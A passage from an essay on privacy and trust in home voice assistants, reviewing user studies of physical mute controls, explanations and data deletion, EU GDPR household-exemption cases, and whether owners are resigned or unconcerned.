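Do and colleagues built Candid Mic, a microphone that lets people see when it has no power. It runs on light and sits in a hinged case. Closing the case blocks the light and disconnects the wires that run through the hinge. Sixteen people with privacy concerns about speakers tried Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, and rated how confident they were that each microphone couldn't hear them when muted. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot. Fourteen participants rated Candid Mic higher.

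This is a narrow form of cognitive trust, the belief that a muted microphone picks up nothing. We can't infer from it whether people felt comfortable with the assistant or trusted the company with what it picked up while the case was open. The comparison also favoured Candid Mic, because participants could see its wires disconnect but nobody told them about the switch inside the Echo.

Some participants suspected a trick. One wondered whether the display that was supposed to show if the microphone had power might be on a separate circuit, and a concealed battery was in fact powering it. The prototype was also too unreliable for people to use freely, so a researcher behind a one-way mirror ran the system with a hidden microphone. Several participants said they would still distrust a microphone if they distrusted its maker, so Do and colleagues suggest that independent companies should make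 microphones for speakers that have none of their own.

A larger online experiment also supports physical controls. In *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants* (2022), Ahmad, Akter and colleagues tested several designs with 261 people, who found built-in physical controls more trustworthy than controls they couldn't touch.

Better access to stored data may also increase trust. Hernández Acosta's thesis includes a second prototype, which lets users filter their recordings by sensitivity and remove them. It scored 3.71 on a scale of trust in automated systems, compared with 2.56 for the Alexa app. It also scored 80 out of 100 for usability, compared with 35 for the Alexa app, so some of the extra trust may have come from the prototype being easier to use.

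Explaining how an assistant works has less predictable effects. For *Ignorance is Bliss*, Seymour and Such analysed 1,290 responses from voice assistant owners in the UK. Each person read one of 24 descriptions of a fictional assistant. All the descriptions explained how it worked, and most added facts about privacy, security or "trust". Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about the assistant.

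The "trust" facts were mostly warnings about reliability, for example that the assistant might mishear someone and order something by accident. People who read them were 0.81 points more worried that the assistant would fail than people who read only the privacy facts. They also thought a privacy breach was more likely, by 0.66 points.

In Seymour and Such's study, privacy concerns were significantly lower after explanations about privacy than after explanations about trust or security, but not significantly different from those after a plain description of how the assistant worked. Seymour and Such conclude that the privacy explanations reduced concern, but the difference may instead have arisen because warnings in the trust and security explanations raised it.

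This experiment also measured cognitive trust, and the explanations affected only trust in the assistant's competence. They did not significantly change whether people trusted the manufacturer to use data only with their consent. The fictional assistant had no named maker, so participants may have relied on their opinion of the company that made their own device. None of these experiments measured emotional trust separately or measured trust in housemates, so they can't show whether our user would feel more at ease with the Echo in the kitchen.

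### The law binds Amazon more than the flatmate

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets our user ask Amazon for a copy of her data and, in many cases, make the company delete it. Companies usually need explicit consent to use a voiceprint to identify someone, and they can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. But she might struggle to use her rights, because she may have to show that recordings in her flatmate's account are of her.

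The GDPR doesn't normally apply to a flatmate. Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under recital 18, an explanatory note in the law's introduction, such activity must have no connection with a profession or business, and companies that provide the means for it are still bound. A flatmate who scrolls through the Alexa history is therefore probably exempt, but the GDPR still applies to Amazon's handling of the same recording.

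The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden had posted information about her colleagues on a website, including that one had injured her foot. The court ruled that publishing to an unlimited audience is not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Both cases came under the law that the GDPR replaced, which had almost the same exemption.

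By the same reasoning, the flatmate would probably lose her exemption if she posted the sertraline recording online, but not if she told her sister about it. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a man's doorbell and cameras could pick up his neighbour's conversations. An English county court judge found that recording sound over such a distance broke data protection law, though county court decisions don't bind other courts. None of these cases involved a speaker inside a shared home, where the exemption is strongest.

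An employer who runs an office speaker can't rely on the exemption. A family that employs a nanny is harder to classify, because it is both a household and an employer. Laws against stalking and harassment can also protect people from one another, but they deal with serious conduct, so they won't stop a flatmate from snooping out of curiosity.

### Are people resigned or just not very worried?

Interviews with Alexa users suggest that low use of privacy controls reflects resignation rather than satisfaction. *She's not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023) describes how these users manage their distrust. According to Wadham College's article *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon*, many were certain that Amazon listened through Alexa, and they showed very little sign of having weighed the risks against the benefits. The University of Oxford reports that a minority unplugged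 or deactivated the assistant, and one got rid of it after comparing it to having a salesman in the room. Many of the others felt there was nothing they could do.

Some users coped by separating Alexa from Amazon, so that they could trust the assistant while distrusting the company. This suggests that people can keep their emotional trust in Alexa without any protection.

For *Data Privacy Concerns Using mHealth Apps and Smart Speakers*, Schroeder, Haug and Gewald (2022) lent Alexa speakers to ten Germans aged 46 to 70 for six months, while another ten people used a health app. Participants were worried at first, but their concerns faded fairly quickly, which the researchers interpret as resignation.

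The same change could also mean that people had judged the risk acceptable. It is reasonable to worry less after six months in which nothing bad happened. The risk that Schroeder and colleagues' participants mentioned most often was more personalised advertising, and plenty of people would accept that in return for a useful device. The average concerns in the British survey were also mild.

Both explanations assume that people know what they are accepting or giving up on, and the German survey suggests that many don't. Only 14% of those owners knew that the company stored their data indefinitely, and more people didn't know about the settings than didn't care about them. Some who answered "I don't care" could also have been resigned, since people may stop caring about something they believe they can't change.

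Researchers could separate these explanations by offering owners a control that takes no effort, such as automatic deletion, and telling them clearly what the company keeps. Resigned owners should want the control, while owners who find the risk acceptable would mostly ignore it. But resigned owners would have to believe that the control worked, and some of Do and colleagues' participants doubted that a microphone was off even after seeing its wires disconnected.

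People can also feel resigned to losing privacy to those they live with. A live-in nanny who is afraid to ask her employer about the smart speaker may feel as powerless as other people feel with Amazon.
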